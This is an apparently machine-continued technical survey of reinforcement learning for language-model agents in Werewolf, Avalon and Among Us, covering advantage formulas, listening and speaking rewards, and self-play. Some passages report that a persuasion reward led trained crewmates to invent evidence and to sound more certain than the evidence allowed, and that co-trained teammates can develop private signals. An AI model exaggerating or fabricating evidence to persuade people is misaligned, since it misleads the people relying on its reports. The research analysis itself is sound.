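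On a difficult deal, the policy might win only two of the eight rollouts. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is −0.5, so each win has an advantage of (1 + 0.5) / 0.87 ≈ +1.73 and each loss (−1 + 0.5) / 0.87 ≈ −0.58. The policy therefore learns more from each rare win than from each loss, because a win has three times the weight. If the policy wins all eight rollouts, every advantage is zero and the deal provides no training signal.

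More generally, if a fraction *p* of the rollouts are wins, each win has an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and each loss has an advantage of −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). These don't depend on the reward values, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as +1 and −1. This difference between the two papers therefore cannot explain why their results differ.

The formula also shows why progress slows as a policy improves. If every rollout had a 57% chance of a win, all eight would end the same way in only about 1% of groups. At 81%, the share would be about 19%. The real shares are probably higher, because some deals are easier than others.

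He and colleagues tested each model by having it control a whole team against Gemma-3-27B in 360 fixed deals, 60 for each side of each game. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 56.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2 | 61.4 | 82.2 |

Reinforcement learning added 21 to 32 percentage points to the models' gains from imitation. The result for Qwen3-4B is repeatable. A second run of the same recipe reached 81.4%. Ten more runs, with half as many deals per update and other changes to save time, averaged 75.0%, and the worst reached 72.5%.

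It is less clear what the models learned. All three finished within 1.4 points of each other, although the largest has about 19 times as many parameters as the smallest. On the same test, GPT-5-mini won 64.4% of its games and GPT-4o won 58.1%. The model with 1.7 billion parameters probably learned a good deal that is specific to these three games or to Gemma-3-27B, rather than becoming better than GPT-5-mini at social reasoning in general. Its gains on games it had not trained on were much smaller.

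### Learning from results without changing the model

A language model can also learn from wins and losses by reading about them. In SPaRTan, a method introduced by He, Zhou and Sap, a model plays ten games against itself, reads the records and results, and writes a strategy playbook that it sees at the start of every later game.

He and colleagues used this method as their prompting baseline. GPT-5 read records of the untrained Qwen3-4B's play and wrote a playbook for each game. With the playbooks, Qwen3-4B won 41.7% of its games, up from 33.3%. The improvement is statistically significant, but imitation raised the win rate almost three times as much, and reinforcement learning then added 24 percentage points. However, a playbook requires only a few games and no training.

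In *SocialGym*'s earlier experiments, a playbook that GPT-5-mini wrote for itself raised its win rate as the Werewolves from 37% to 67%, but made little difference in Spyfall or in Resistance, a close relative of Avalon. GPT-5-mini then played more games with the playbook and revised it, but the later versions did no better overall than the first.

Advice that a model writes without playing can also do harm. In another test, GPT-5-mini wrote a playbook from the rules alone and revised it twice. The playbook recommended test votes, in which a player votes for someone to see who defends them. Villagers who followed it cast 48% of their votes for a Werewolf, compared with 68% without it. Reinforcement learning would tend to discourage test votes, because Villagers who used them would lose more often. He, Zhou and Sap left open whether training on results would bring broader improvements than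 playbooks, and training on results clearly did so on the three training games.

### Why the papers disagree

The two papers' results do not directly contradict each other because the papers differ in many ways, including what they measured. The six-game curves show how often a side won when one of its members was in training. He and colleagues also trained one seat, but they tested the policy by having it play every seat on a team.

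The same amount of learning can look much larger when the trained policy plays every majority-side seat instead of one. Suppose three majority-side players vote, the hidden player is ejected if at least two of them are right, and each is right half the time. They succeed in 50% of votes. If one player improves to 80%, the group succeeds 65% of the time, and if all three do, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The same policy would therefore gain 15 points when measured in one seat and about 40 when measured in all three. The single-seat gain would also be hard to see on a noisy curve. Neither paper reports both measurements for the same policy.

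The runs that rewarded only wins and losses in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* apparently started from ordinary pretrained models, since the paper mentions no imitation stage. A model with no training on the game may lose because it breaks the required format or forgets its role, and those losses are weak evidence about its reasoning. He and colleagues always trained their Qwen models by imitation before using reinforcement learning, so their experiments cannot show whether imitation was necessary.

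Imitation doesn't seem to have helped simply by making wins more common. In One Night Werewolf and Deception, the policy already won about half its games, and the imitation-trained Qwen3-1.7B started at a similar win rate before rising to 81%. So GRPO had plenty of wins and losses to compare in all these cases.

Jiang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate games between human experts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to play every seat in Werewolf. Members of the winning side received 1 and the others 0, with a reduced reward for players who were eliminated early. The Werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The researchers warn that training easily failed without three precautions: the initial imitation, a filter that removed the reward for poor turns, and stopping early when text quality declined.

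Jiang and colleagues say they took these precautions because one side wins every game of Werewolf, however badly everyone plays. If a single model controls all the players, some of its turns will earn a reward even if the players are repeating their instructions or mixing languages. Imitation makes such text less likely from the start. But they did not test the precautions separately. Their reward also did not depend on results alone, because GPT-5 judged which turns to filter out.

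The other paper, *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that imitation is not always enough. It trained Qwen3-8B to imitate GPT-5.4 using 60 recorded games of Avalon. Qwen3-8B's win rate against GPT-5.4 was 30.0% before imitation, 28.7% after it, and 36.2% after further training with GRPO. These results were obtained without the library of reusable strategies that is the main part of the paper's method. Each figure has an uncertainty of about ten points, so neither stage had a clear effect. GPT-5.4 was also a much stronger opponent than Gemma-3-27B.

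**Repeated deals.** GRPO can only separate good play from good luck if the rollouts in a group have similar chances of winning. Suppose a group contains four Werewolf rollouts, three of which win, and four Villager rollouts, one of which wins. The mean reward is halfway between a win and a loss, so each win has an advantage of +1 and each loss −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the Werewolf rollouts and −2 for the Villager rollouts. Training would make whatever the policy did as a Werewolf more likely on balance, and whatever it did as a Villager less likely, just because Werewolves win more often.

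If every rollout in a group starts from the same deal, the policy always has the same role, and the advantages in each group add up to zero. He et al. trained this way. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* says only that the rollouts in a group come from the same or comparable conditions. If "comparable" allowed different roles, mixing them could have added a lot of noise to the six-game runs. Neither paper compares repeated deals with new ones.

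**Mixing roles** is the explanation that the fixed-role Avalon experiment tests most directly, and it does not account for the failure of three of the four roles. The results of He and colleagues also count against it. Their policy learned three games at once and improved on both the majority side and the hidden side. Mixing roles across a training run therefore seems manageable, at least when each group of rollouts keeps the role fixed.

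In the six-game runs, the policy's teammates were pretrained models with no training in the game. They may have ignored good arguments or voted at random, in which case better play by the policy would rarely have changed the result. The teammates in the other paper had all been trained to imitate winning players. Neither paper varied teammate quality while keeping everything else the same.

He and colleagues tested whether the gains depended on training against Gemma-3-27B. A version trained by self-play, which never played Gemma during reinforcement learning, won 68.6% of its games against it after 40 updates, up from 56.7%. The early gains therefore did not require training against Gemma.

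**Length of training.** The main run's win rate on the training games rose from 56.7% to 68.1% after 40 updates (about 11,500 games), 81.1% after 180 and 85.6% after 240, although by then the policy was getting worse at games it had not trained on. The ten lighter runs averaged 65% after 60 updates, 70% after 120 and 75% after 180, with no further gain by 240. These checkpoints isolate the effect of longer training, but only for this recipe. The other paper doesn't give the number of updates in its six-game runs or the number of games in each update. If those runs involved only a few thousand games, even a working recipe might have shown little progress.

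The choice of games could also matter, because the 81% is an average over three games and Werewolf is the only game on which both papers trained a policy with a win-loss reward. Still, He and colleagues found progress in Werewolf itself. After reinforcement learning, all the Villagers voted for the same Werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 test games, and they won 36 of those. With the imitation model, the Villagers did this in only 15 games and won nine of them.

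*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports much higher win rates with other rewards, but these do not settle the dispute because the runs differed in more than the reward. Those runs trained every player on one side, while the six-game runs trained a single seat. The researchers mention that rewarding wins had been unstable in preliminary runs, but they give no figures.

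Two more runs of He and colleagues' recipe would answer the main open questions. One would skip imitation, and the other would keep it but use a new deal for every rollout.

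## Rewarding correct suspicion and informative messages in Among Us

Wins and losses alone are a weak guide to which messages helped, so Sarkar and colleagues add feedback after each message, based on how strongly each crewmate suspects the true impostor and whether the message strengthened that suspicion. In their experiments, crewmates trained with this feedback won about twice as often as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training crewmates to suspect the right player seems to account for most of the gain, and rewarding what they say for much less.

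### The game as a stream of text

The standard map is a two-by-two grid of rooms, and each of the four crewmates has four tasks. After describing a player's surroundings, the software lists the legal actions, such as going north, waiting, doing a task or reporting a body. Each action corresponds to a single token, so the model acts by predicting one token from the list. Moving between rooms takes time, and the text shown to the impostor includes the time left before it can kill again.

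When a crewmate reports a body, the software announces who died and who found them. Players then discuss in messages of up to 20 tokens, which they can end early with a line break. The researchers chose that limit because it is roughly the length of the longest ready-made messages in the original game's "quick chat", but here players can write whatever they like. Players can abstain in the vote that follows, and the vote ejects nobody if abstentions win.

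The extra feedback comes from polling every living crewmate, before the discussion and after each message, on whom they would eject if they had to vote immediately. The polls don't affect the game. With three crewmates left and eight messages, one discussion yields 27 measurements of how strongly a crewmate suspects the impostor, compared with a single win or loss from the whole game.

The players run on RWKV, an open language model that keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text instead of attending to all of it. Each new token therefore takes the same time and memory however long the game has lasted. Most of the experiments use the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

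### The outcome reward and the KL penalty

The basic method is reinforcement learning on the game's rewards with a KL penalty. Training minimizes this loss:

*L*_RL = −E Σₜ [ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ − *λ*_NL log( π(*a*ₜ|*τ*ₜ) / π_RWKV(*a*ₜ|*τ*ₜ) ) ]

Here E is an average over games, *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *γ* is the discount on later rewards, and *a*ₜ is what the player did or wrote given the history *τ*ₜ. The logarithm compares the policy with the original RWKV model. If the policy is twice as likely as RWKV to make a given choice, the logarithm is 0.69. The weight *λ*_NL is 0.05, so the penalty for that choice is about 0.035. A choice that has become less likely gets a small bonus, but the logarithm averaged over the policy's own choices equals the KL divergence, which is never negative.

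The formula in the paper has a plus sign before *λ*_NL, which is almost certainly a misprint. Because there is a minus sign in front of the whole expression, minimizing the printed formula would reward the policy for drifting away from RWKV. But the paper's text and Sarkar and colleagues' conference poster both describe the term as a constraint that keeps discussions in natural language. The version above penalizes drift.

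### The listening loss

The listening loss trains crewmates to identify the impostor. For each living crewmate at each poll, it is

*L*_L = −log π(*q*|*τ*ₜ)

where *q* is the vote for the true impostor. A crewmate who gives that vote a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11.

This is supervised learning, because the software supplies the correct answer and training raises its probability directly. The policy can learn which vote is right without first casting it by chance and winning the game. The loss also trains the policy to use evidence from outside the discussion. For example, a crewmate who saw the kill should be almost certain who the impostor is at the first poll, before anyone has spoken.

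The logarithm discourages overconfidence. Suppose that, given the evidence, Green has a 60% chance of being the impostor, and Yellow and Blue have a 20% chance each. A crewmate whose beliefs match those probabilities has an average loss of 0.95. A crewmate who puts 98% on Green and 1% on each of the others has a very low loss when Green is the impostor, but such a high loss otherwise that the average rises to 1.85.

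Almost any recorded game can provide training data for this loss, even one that nobody played well. Sarkar and colleagues trained a listening-only policy on games in which players moved at random and the untrained RWKV model wrote their messages. Those messages can't have contained much useful information, so this policy probably learned mainly from what players saw in the rooms. It later served as a fixed teammate and opponent for other policies.

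### The speaking reward

A message has no correct answer to imitate, so the researchers judge it by its effect. Let *B*ₜ be the sum of the living crewmates' beliefs in the true impostor:

*B*ₜ = Σₖ πₖ(*q*|*τ*ₜᵏ)

The crewmate who has just spoken receives

*r*ₜˢ = *B*ₜ − *B*ₜ′

where *t*′ is the time of the previous poll. Suppose three crewmates give the true impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After a message, these become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The sum rises from 1.0 to 1.8, so the speaker earns 0.8. If the message had moved the same amount of suspicion onto an innocent player, the reward would have been negative.

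These rewards can be large compared with the reward for winning the game. If three crewmates each start with a belief of one third in the right answer, their total belief is 1, and it rises to 3 if they all become certain of that answer. Because the researchers gave the speaking reward a weight of 1, the messages that caused this increase would earn 2 in total, compared with +1 for each crewmate if they win.

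The changes over a discussion with eight messages add up to the total change in belief, because each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(*B*₁ − *B*₀) + (*B*₂ − *B*₁) + … + (*B*₈ − *B*₇) = *B*₈ − *B*₀

Here is how the first half of a discussion might go:

| Speaker | Total belief before | Total belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (crewmate) | 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
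| Green (impostor) | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Blue (crewmate) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pink (crewmate) | 1.5 | 2.2 | +0.7 |

The four changes add up to +1.2, the rise from 1.0 to 2.2. The crewmates earned more, 1.5 in total, because the drop after the impostor's message does not count against any of them. The training formula also discounts later rewards, so what the crewmates optimize differs slightly from this sum.

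Because of this sum, the group can't collect unlimited reward by talking. Repeating an accusation that everyone already believes earns no reward, and a crewmate who confuses the others and then corrects the mistake only regains the reward they lost.

The speaking reward does not guarantee that each speaker gets the share they deserve. Suppose Yellow says that Purple was alive in room (1, 0) a moment before the murder, and Blue then says that only Green went in after that. Neither statement alone identifies Green. The crewmates' beliefs jump after Blue's message, so Blue gets the whole speaking reward and Yellow gets none. Yellow benefits only if the crewmates win or if one of Yellow's later messages changes someone's mind. The random speaking order helps a little, because in other games the same kinds of statements will come in the opposite order.

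Sarkar and colleagues describe the reward as a model of the causal effect of a message. However, it only measures how beliefs change from before the message to after it, without comparing that change to what would have happened if the speaker had said something else. If polled beliefs shift merely because the history has grown longer, the speaker is still rewarded or penalized for the shift.

The reward formula adds up the beliefs of all living crewmates, including the speaker, although the paper's introduction says the reward depends on the beliefs of the "other crewmates". The explanation on Sarkar and colleagues' project page matches the formula. In the earlier example, including the speaker's belief makes no difference if the speaker is the crewmate who stayed at 0.5. If the speaker is the one who went from 0.2 to 0.6, half of the reward of 0.8 comes from the speaker becoming more convinced.

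That can easily happen with a language model, because its own message becomes part of the text it reads at the next poll. A model that has just written "I believe Green is the impostor" may well give a higher probability to voting for Green. A crewmate could therefore earn some reward for a correct accusation that persuaded nobody else. The paper doesn't test leaving the speaker out of the sum, which would be a simple change.

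The speaking reward encourages exaggeration because it adds up plain probabilities, without the logarithm used in the listening loss. In the earlier case, Green is guilty with a probability of 60%, and Yellow and Blue with 20% each. A listener whose beliefs match the evidence gives the true impostor an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. If a message makes the listener certain that it was Green, the average rises to 0.60. The speaker can expect to gain 0.16 per listener by sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

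This does not necessarily harm the vote. Crewmates who spread their votes according to the evidence often eject nobody, while a group that unites behind the likeliest suspect is right 60% of the time. But the reward then favors persuasive messages over accurate descriptions of the evidence, and some trained crewmates invented evidence. The listening loss works against this by penalizing listeners who believe an exaggerated claim.

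### Earlier rewards for influence

Researchers had rewarded agents for influencing each other before language models played such games. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an agent extra reward when its action affects what another agent does next. The method calculates how the second agent would have responded to several other actions the first could have taken, then averages these responses to get what the second agent would do if it ignored the first. The reward increases with the KL divergence between the second agent's actual response probabilities and this average.

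Suppose a speaker is equally likely to accuse Green or Yellow, and a listener then votes for the accused player with 80% probability. Averaged over the two possible accusations, the listener votes for each player half the time. Either accusation raises the listener's probability of voting for the accused player from 50% to 80%, which gives an influence reward of 0.19 in both cases. If Green is the impostor and the listener started with a 50% probability of voting for Green, the speaking reward for this listener would be +0.3 for accusing Green and −0.3 for accusing Yellow.

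The older reward compares a message with real alternatives, so it comes closer to measuring a causal effect. But in a game like Among Us, it gives the same reward for misleading a teammate as for informing one. Sarkar and colleagues can limit the reward to useful influence because they have the correct answer.

The division into speaking and listening also has a precedent in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), which studied agents that have to develop a language from nothing. The paper describes a joint exploration problem, in which sending informative messages is useless until someone pays attention to them, and paying attention is useless until the messages are informative. It addresses this by adding training biases towards "positive signalling" for the sender and "positive listening" for the receiver. In a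 more complex environment, agents with these biases performed better than agents without them.

In that line of work, positive listening means that messages affect behavior, whether or not the effect is good. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures it by training a small network to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received, with better predictions indicating stronger listening. A crewmate who believed every accusation, including the impostor's, would score highly on this measure. The listening loss in Among Us instead rewards crewmates for reaching the right conclusion, which sometimes means ignoring a message.

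Among Us has the same joint exploration problem. If crewmates respond to messages at random, the speaking reward is random too. The listening loss trains them to respond meaningfully, and only then can the speaking reward be reliably higher for helpful messages than for useless ones. Pretraining also makes the problem easier, because a pretrained RWKV model already captures some of what an accusation means.

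### The world-modelling loss

The last term trains the policy to predict the next observation, *o*ₜ₊₁, from its history and its latest action:

*L*_WM = −E Σₜ *λ*_WM log π(*o*ₜ₊₁|*τ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The loss for predicting observations is meant to keep training stable, and it gives no credit for winning or for suspecting the right player. Since RWKV compresses the past into a fixed-size summary, learning to predict observations trains the model to keep the details it will need later. The loss also makes trained models less likely to write action tokens during discussions.

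Sarkar and colleagues note that the world-modelling loss, which trains a model to predict lines such as "You see Player Green leaving", also makes it more likely to write similar lines in a discussion. This makes it harder to explain why trained crewmates offer evidence such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body is in that room. The speaking reward may have taught them that such statements persuade others, or the world-modelling loss may have taught them the wording. The paper reports no run that removes only the world-modelling loss.

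Put together, the full method minimizes

*L* = *L*_RL − *λ*_S E Σₜ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜˢ + *λ*_L E Σₜ *L*_L + *L*_WM

with *λ*_S = 1, *λ*_L = 3 and *λ*_WM = 1. PPO optimizes the reward terms, using 30 games at a time. Each model trained in under 48 hours on a single A40 processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, which is far less computing power than the larger Werewolf models needed.

### What each part contributes

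Sarkar and colleagues trained versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different parts of the method and compared how often the crewmates won in the standard set-up. They ran the training with three random seeds. In every test game, the listening-only policy played the impostor and one of the crewmates.

The untrained model and an untrained RWKV model with 7 billion parameters each won less than 20% of their games. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards raised the win rate well above that of the larger model, but these crewmates remained poor at identifying the impostor. When this training started from the listening-only policy, which could already identify the impostor, the crewmates soon lost that skill and went back to voting for every player with equal probability.

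The crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so the improvement from reinforcement learning probably came largely from better movement and task completion. If three crewmates and the impostor each vote at random for one of the other three players, the vote ejects the impostor only about 19% of the time. If each crewmate instead picks the impostor 60% of the time, the ejection rate rises to about 50%.

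Adding the listening loss to reinforcement learning produced another large increase in the win rate. Adding the speaking reward as well made the win rate more than three times that of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. It was also double that of reinforcement learning alone according to the paper, or nearly double according to the poster.

The researchers acknowledge that the last step, adding training in speaking to training in listening, made a relatively small difference. Crewmates who had learned to listen already shared their suspicions in discussions without being rewarded for it. One likely reason is that the same network casts votes and writes messages. Training that makes it more likely to choose Green in a poll may also make it more likely to name Green in a sentence.

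Even that small difference may not be due to the speaking reward. According to the appendix, the listening weight was 3.0 for the full method and 0.1 for the version without the speaking reward. The researchers say the weight strongly affected stability, so they may have needed different values to get each version to train. But the full method put 30 times as much weight on identifying the impostor, which could account for some or all of its advantage. A fairer test would give both versions the same weight, or tune the weight for each and report the range of results.

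The experiment therefore gives good evidence for the listening loss and weak evidence for the speaking reward. The three seeds show how much results vary between training runs, but three runs are not many for judging a small difference.

Training changed the messages. The untrained model tended to drift off the subject, inventing a wider story around the game and role-playing as a crewmate in it. Crewmates trained with the full method often accused the impostor directly or at least mentioned them by name. Their discussions were still crude, with lines such as "Utterances on everyone except Player 3."

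In one discussion on Sarkar and colleagues' project page, a crewmate says that players 4 and 0 are both innocent but later votes against player 4, the impostor, whom the group ejects. The researchers take this as a sign that naming a player raises suspicion even when the message defends them.

Training could easily teach listeners to suspect whichever player is named most often. If crewmates name the impostor more than anyone else, a listener can lower its loss this way without understanding the sentences. Speakers then get more reward for naming their suspect, which makes names an even better clue. A rise in the speaking reward therefore doesn't prove that crewmates are learning to give or understand reasons.

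### Different maps, tasks and numbers of players

During training, the researchers varied the game so that crewmates wouldn't learn a routine for one map. Each game used a row of three rooms, a two-by-two grid or a two-by-three grid, and each crewmate had three, four or five tasks. Every game had four crewmates and one impostor.

The tests went somewhat further:

| What varied | Used in training | Also used in tests |
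|---|---|---|
| Grid of rooms | 1×3, 2×2, 2×3 | 2×1, 3×2 |
| Tasks per crewmate | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Players, including the impostor | 5 | 4, 6 |

The training methods ranked broadly the same throughout, and win rates in the new settings followed the trends in the familiar ones. The shape of the map made little difference. Smaller maps tended to be easier for the crewmates, since an impostor has trouble finding a victim without witnesses. More tasks made the game harder for the crewmates because they were less likely to finish them.

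The number of players mattered most, and the rules help explain why. In a five-player game, the first murder leaves three crewmates and the impostor. If the group then ejects a crewmate by mistake, only two are left, and the next murder ends the game unless they finish their tasks first. In a six-player game, the same mistake leaves three crewmates, so they can survive another murder and hold another vote. In a four-player game, the crewmates lose after one murder and one mistaken ejection.

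These tests show that the crewmates didn't just memorize a few maps, but the tests changed the game only slightly. A three-by-two grid is a two-by-three grid turned on its side, and the rules and vocabulary stayed the same. The comparison of methods also used the same frozen policy to play the impostor each time, although in separate experiments with iterated self-play, impostors learned to respond to the crewmates' strategies.

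### Learning without human demonstrations

Sarkar and colleagues say that their method trains language models to hold productive discussions "without any human demonstrations". This claim is justified in the narrow sense that the models had no recordings of people playing the game to imitate. By contrast, MaKTO began by imitating expert Werewolf players, and Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned from a large number of human games. Sarkar and colleagues' list of training settings does include a weight labelled "BC", a common abbreviation for behavioral cloning, or imitation, but their equations don't use it and the text doesn't explain it.

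The method still depends heavily on human language. RWKV learned English from a large amount of human writing before it played the game, and the KL penalty keeps its messages close to that English throughout training. That writing may also have included text about Among Us, a very popular game. The experiments show that a model that already knows a language can improve its discussions without examples of people playing the game. Whether agents could develop such discussions with no human data is a separate question, closer to the problem that Eccles and colleagues studied, and the experiments don't answer it.

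Instead of demonstrations, the method uses the identity of the impostor. The listening loss needs it as the correct vote, and the speaking reward measures the crewmates' beliefs about it. This information is already available because the game software assigns the roles. Using it gives the method an advantage over training a language model on its own opinion of its answers, which can reinforce the model's errors. The listening loss keeps correcting the crewmates' beliefs against the facts of the game.

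Outside games, the purpose of a discussion is often to find the correct answer. To train models to discuss the cause of a machine fault, for example, engineers would need many past cases whose cause was known. The models would not need the answer after training, just as trained crewmates don't need it during play. But someone would have to choose a question with a definite answer and list the possible answers in advance. Sarkar and colleagues call this dependence on the task a key limitation and suggest that future agents might work out for themselves which facts about a situation are worth predicting.

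## Choosing teammates and opponents, and how training breaks down

The speaking reward measures how a message changes other players' beliefs, so what a model learns from it depends on who those players are. The same is true of a reward for winning. Researchers therefore have to decide which models to use as the other players and whether to train those models too. A poor choice can produce models that win nearly every training game without learning to discuss anything.

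### Options for the other seats

The simplest option is a fixed opponent, a model whose weights never change. A rising win rate then means the policy is improving against that opponent, but it may only be learning the opponent's habits. *MARSHAL* (2025) compared self-play with training against fixed expert opponents in simple board and card games. The agents trained against experts overfitted, and the one that specialized in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, became much worse at games other than poker.

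A fixed opponent can also be too strong. According to *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), such an opponent may play so differently from the policy that it disrupts learning. Self-play worked best in that paper's experiments.

Self-play keeps the opponent near the policy's own level, but the policy can forget how to beat earlier opponents. For example, Villagers might learn to see through Werewolves who claim to be the Seer, then lose that skill once the Werewolves stop making the claim. Fictitious self-play addresses this by training each side against a mixture of all the other side's past strategies. As *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, many of those strategies are too weak or too strong for an agent to learn much from, so a prioritized form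 picks the more challenging ones more often. Xu and colleagues' population of prompted styles and earlier policies also exposes the Werewolf agent to varied opponents.

The last option is to put one model in every seat, so that each game provides training data from all the players. In a hidden-role game, the model then plays its own teammates as well as its opponents, and teammates who learn together can develop private signals.

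### Training crewmates and impostors in turn

Sarkar and colleagues wanted crewmates who could cope with an impostor that adapts to them, so they trained the two sides in turn against earlier versions of each other. The impostor minimizes

*L*_imp = *L*_RL + *λ*_S E Σₜ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜˢ

where *r*ₜˢ is still the change in the crewmates' total belief in the true impostor. The crewmates' loss has a minus sign in front of this term, and the impostor's has a plus. If the impostor's message lowers the total from 1.8 to 1.5, the impostor earns 0.3. It therefore gets feedback on each lie without having to win the game.

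The researchers summarize the contest with an exploitability curve, which shows two crewmate win rates for each round of training. The lower line is the win rate of that round's crewmates against an impostor trained specifically to beat them. The upper line is the win rate of new crewmates trained specifically to beat that round's impostor.

Suppose some crewmates win 80% of their games against the current impostor, but only 35% after a new impostor trains against them. New crewmates then train against that impostor and win 75%, 40 points more. Both sides were relying on strategies that an opponent could learn to beat. If these last two win rates later reach 52% and 55%, neither side can gain much by adapting.

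The reasoning behind the two lines is a simple inequality. If *W*(*x*, *y*) is the win rate of crewmate strategy *x* against impostor strategy *y*, then

min over *y′* of *W*(*x*, *y′*) ≤ *W*(*x*, *y*) ≤ max over *x′* of *W*(*x′*, *y*)

The left side is what the crewmates can guarantee against any impostor, and the right side is the most that any crewmates could achieve against this impostor.

After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the random seed. The lower line had already risen sharply after the first round, so even crewmates who had trained only against an untrained impostor were hard to exploit. The trained impostors imitated the way crewmates talk and answered accusations by accusing someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor.

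Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the crewmates' strategies are very robust, but the result covers only the impostors that this training could find. The inequality applies to the best possible opponents, whereas PPO only finds good ones. If the impostor learns badly, the lower line is too high, and if the new crewmates learn badly, the upper line is too low, so weak training on both sides can make the gap look small. The impostors were also small language models, and a model that lies more skillfully might do better against the same crewmates.

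### Training one seat, one team or both teams

He et al. compared three ways of filling the seats, all starting from the same imitation-trained Qwen3-4B. In single-seat training, their main method, the policy plays one seat with frozen teammates against Gemma-3-27B. In whole-team training, it plays every seat on one team against Gemma. In self-play, it plays both teams, and the algorithm calculates advantages for each team separately.

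| Seats under training | Training games, early | Training games, 180 updates | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat | 68.1% (40 updates) | 81.1% | 54.4% (180 updates) |
| One whole team | 67.5% (60 updates) | 80.3% | 46.7% (120 updates) |
| Both teams | 68.6% (40 updates) | collapsed near update 90 | 42.8% (40 updates) |

All the figures are win rates against Gemma, with the policy playing a whole team. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 56.7% on the training games and 39.7% on the held-out games.

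The three methods improved at similar rates at first. Whole-team training has up to four times as many turns to learn from in each game, but it did not improve faster. One reason may be that those turns all share one result, so they provide less independent information than the same number of turns from separate games.

The self-play policy began writing until it reached the token limit near update 90, and it did so again when the researchers restarted the run. The main single-seat run, its repeat and ten lighter runs all finished without collapsing. This is fairly good evidence that single-seat training is more stable, although there were far fewer self-play runs.

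The evidence for better performance on held-out games is weaker. The 54.4% comes from the best checkpoint of the main single-seat run. The repeat run scored only 38.1% after the same number of updates, and the ten lighter runs averaged 45.8% at the end, slightly below the whole-team result. Another run could easily reverse the ranking of single-seat and whole-team training. The test also puts self-play at a disadvantage, because the other two methods had trained against Gemma and self-play had not.

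He and colleagues do not establish why self-play collapsed. It may have collapsed because every player was changing at once. In single-seat training, a policy that starts to ramble still faces frozen players whose votes depend on ordinary speech, so rambling probably makes it lose more games. In self-play, the other players deteriorate along with it, and one team still wins and is rewarded even if everyone rambles.

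*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides limited support for freezing a role. It studied a model that both sets and solves coding problems. The model's output became less varied during training, but more slowly when the problem-setting role was frozen. The paper suggests that updating both roles doubles the pressure on the model. The support is limited because loss of variety is a different symptom from endless text, and setting coding problems is very different from playing Werewolf.

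### One model for every participant

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained one model on both sides for longer, running 400 updates in two-player games such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Without a special correction, the model stopped reasoning after about 200 updates and wrote empty thinking sections before its moves.

Their correction is a separate running average of the reward for each role in each game:

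*b* ← *αb* + (1 − *α*)*R*, and *A* = *R* − *b*

Here *R* is the player's result, *b* is the average for that role and *α* determines how slowly the average changes. Suppose the player who moves first wins 60% of games, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average is then +0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second, so a win gives the first player an advantage of 0.8 and the second an advantage of 1.2. The model therefore gets no extra credit for having the easier role.

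Liu and colleagues also found that training against fixed opponents led to overfitting, while self-play kept improving. In the experiments of He and colleagues, a fixed opponent worked better, and self-play collapsed even though they too calculated advantages separately for each side. The difference may come from the games, since tic-tac-toe has no teammates and little room for rambling, and a fixed strategy is easier to exploit there than in a six-player discussion.

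Jiang and colleagues' method, OMAR, uses one model to play every participant in a group conversation. For each participant, the model receives the conversation so far and a private description of their role. It writes all of their messages at once, and the participants see each other's messages at the start of the next turn. This is efficient, but a Werewolf player can no longer answer an accusation in the same turn it is made. The training batch contains one sample per active participant, so it shrinks as players leave the game.

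OMAR's turn-level advantages come from a value function that predicts the reward at the end of every turn. The method works backwards from the last turn:

*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ
*A*ₜ = *δ*ₜ + *γλA*ₜ₊₁

*V*ₜ is the prediction at turn *t*, and *r*ₜ is zero until the final turn. The constant *λ* controls how strongly prediction errors on later turns affect the advantages of earlier turns. Suppose a player's three predictions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and the player's side then wins, for a reward of 1. With *γ* = 1 and *λ* = 0, the three advantages are −0.2, +0.5 and +0.2. Training discourages what the player did on the first turn, even though the side won, because the prediction then fell from 0.5 to 0.3. With *λ* = 1, the first turn's advantage would be +0.5, the final reward minus the first prediction.

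OMAR then treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the turn's last token and repeats the calculation over the tokens in that turn. The method can separate good turns from bad ones only if the value function predicts accurately, which is difficult in a game where most players are hiding something.

In Werewolf, only the winning side earns a reward, and winners who left the game early receive 75% of it. A Seer who reveals useful information, dies for it and helps the Villagers win earns less than a Villager who stays quiet and survives.

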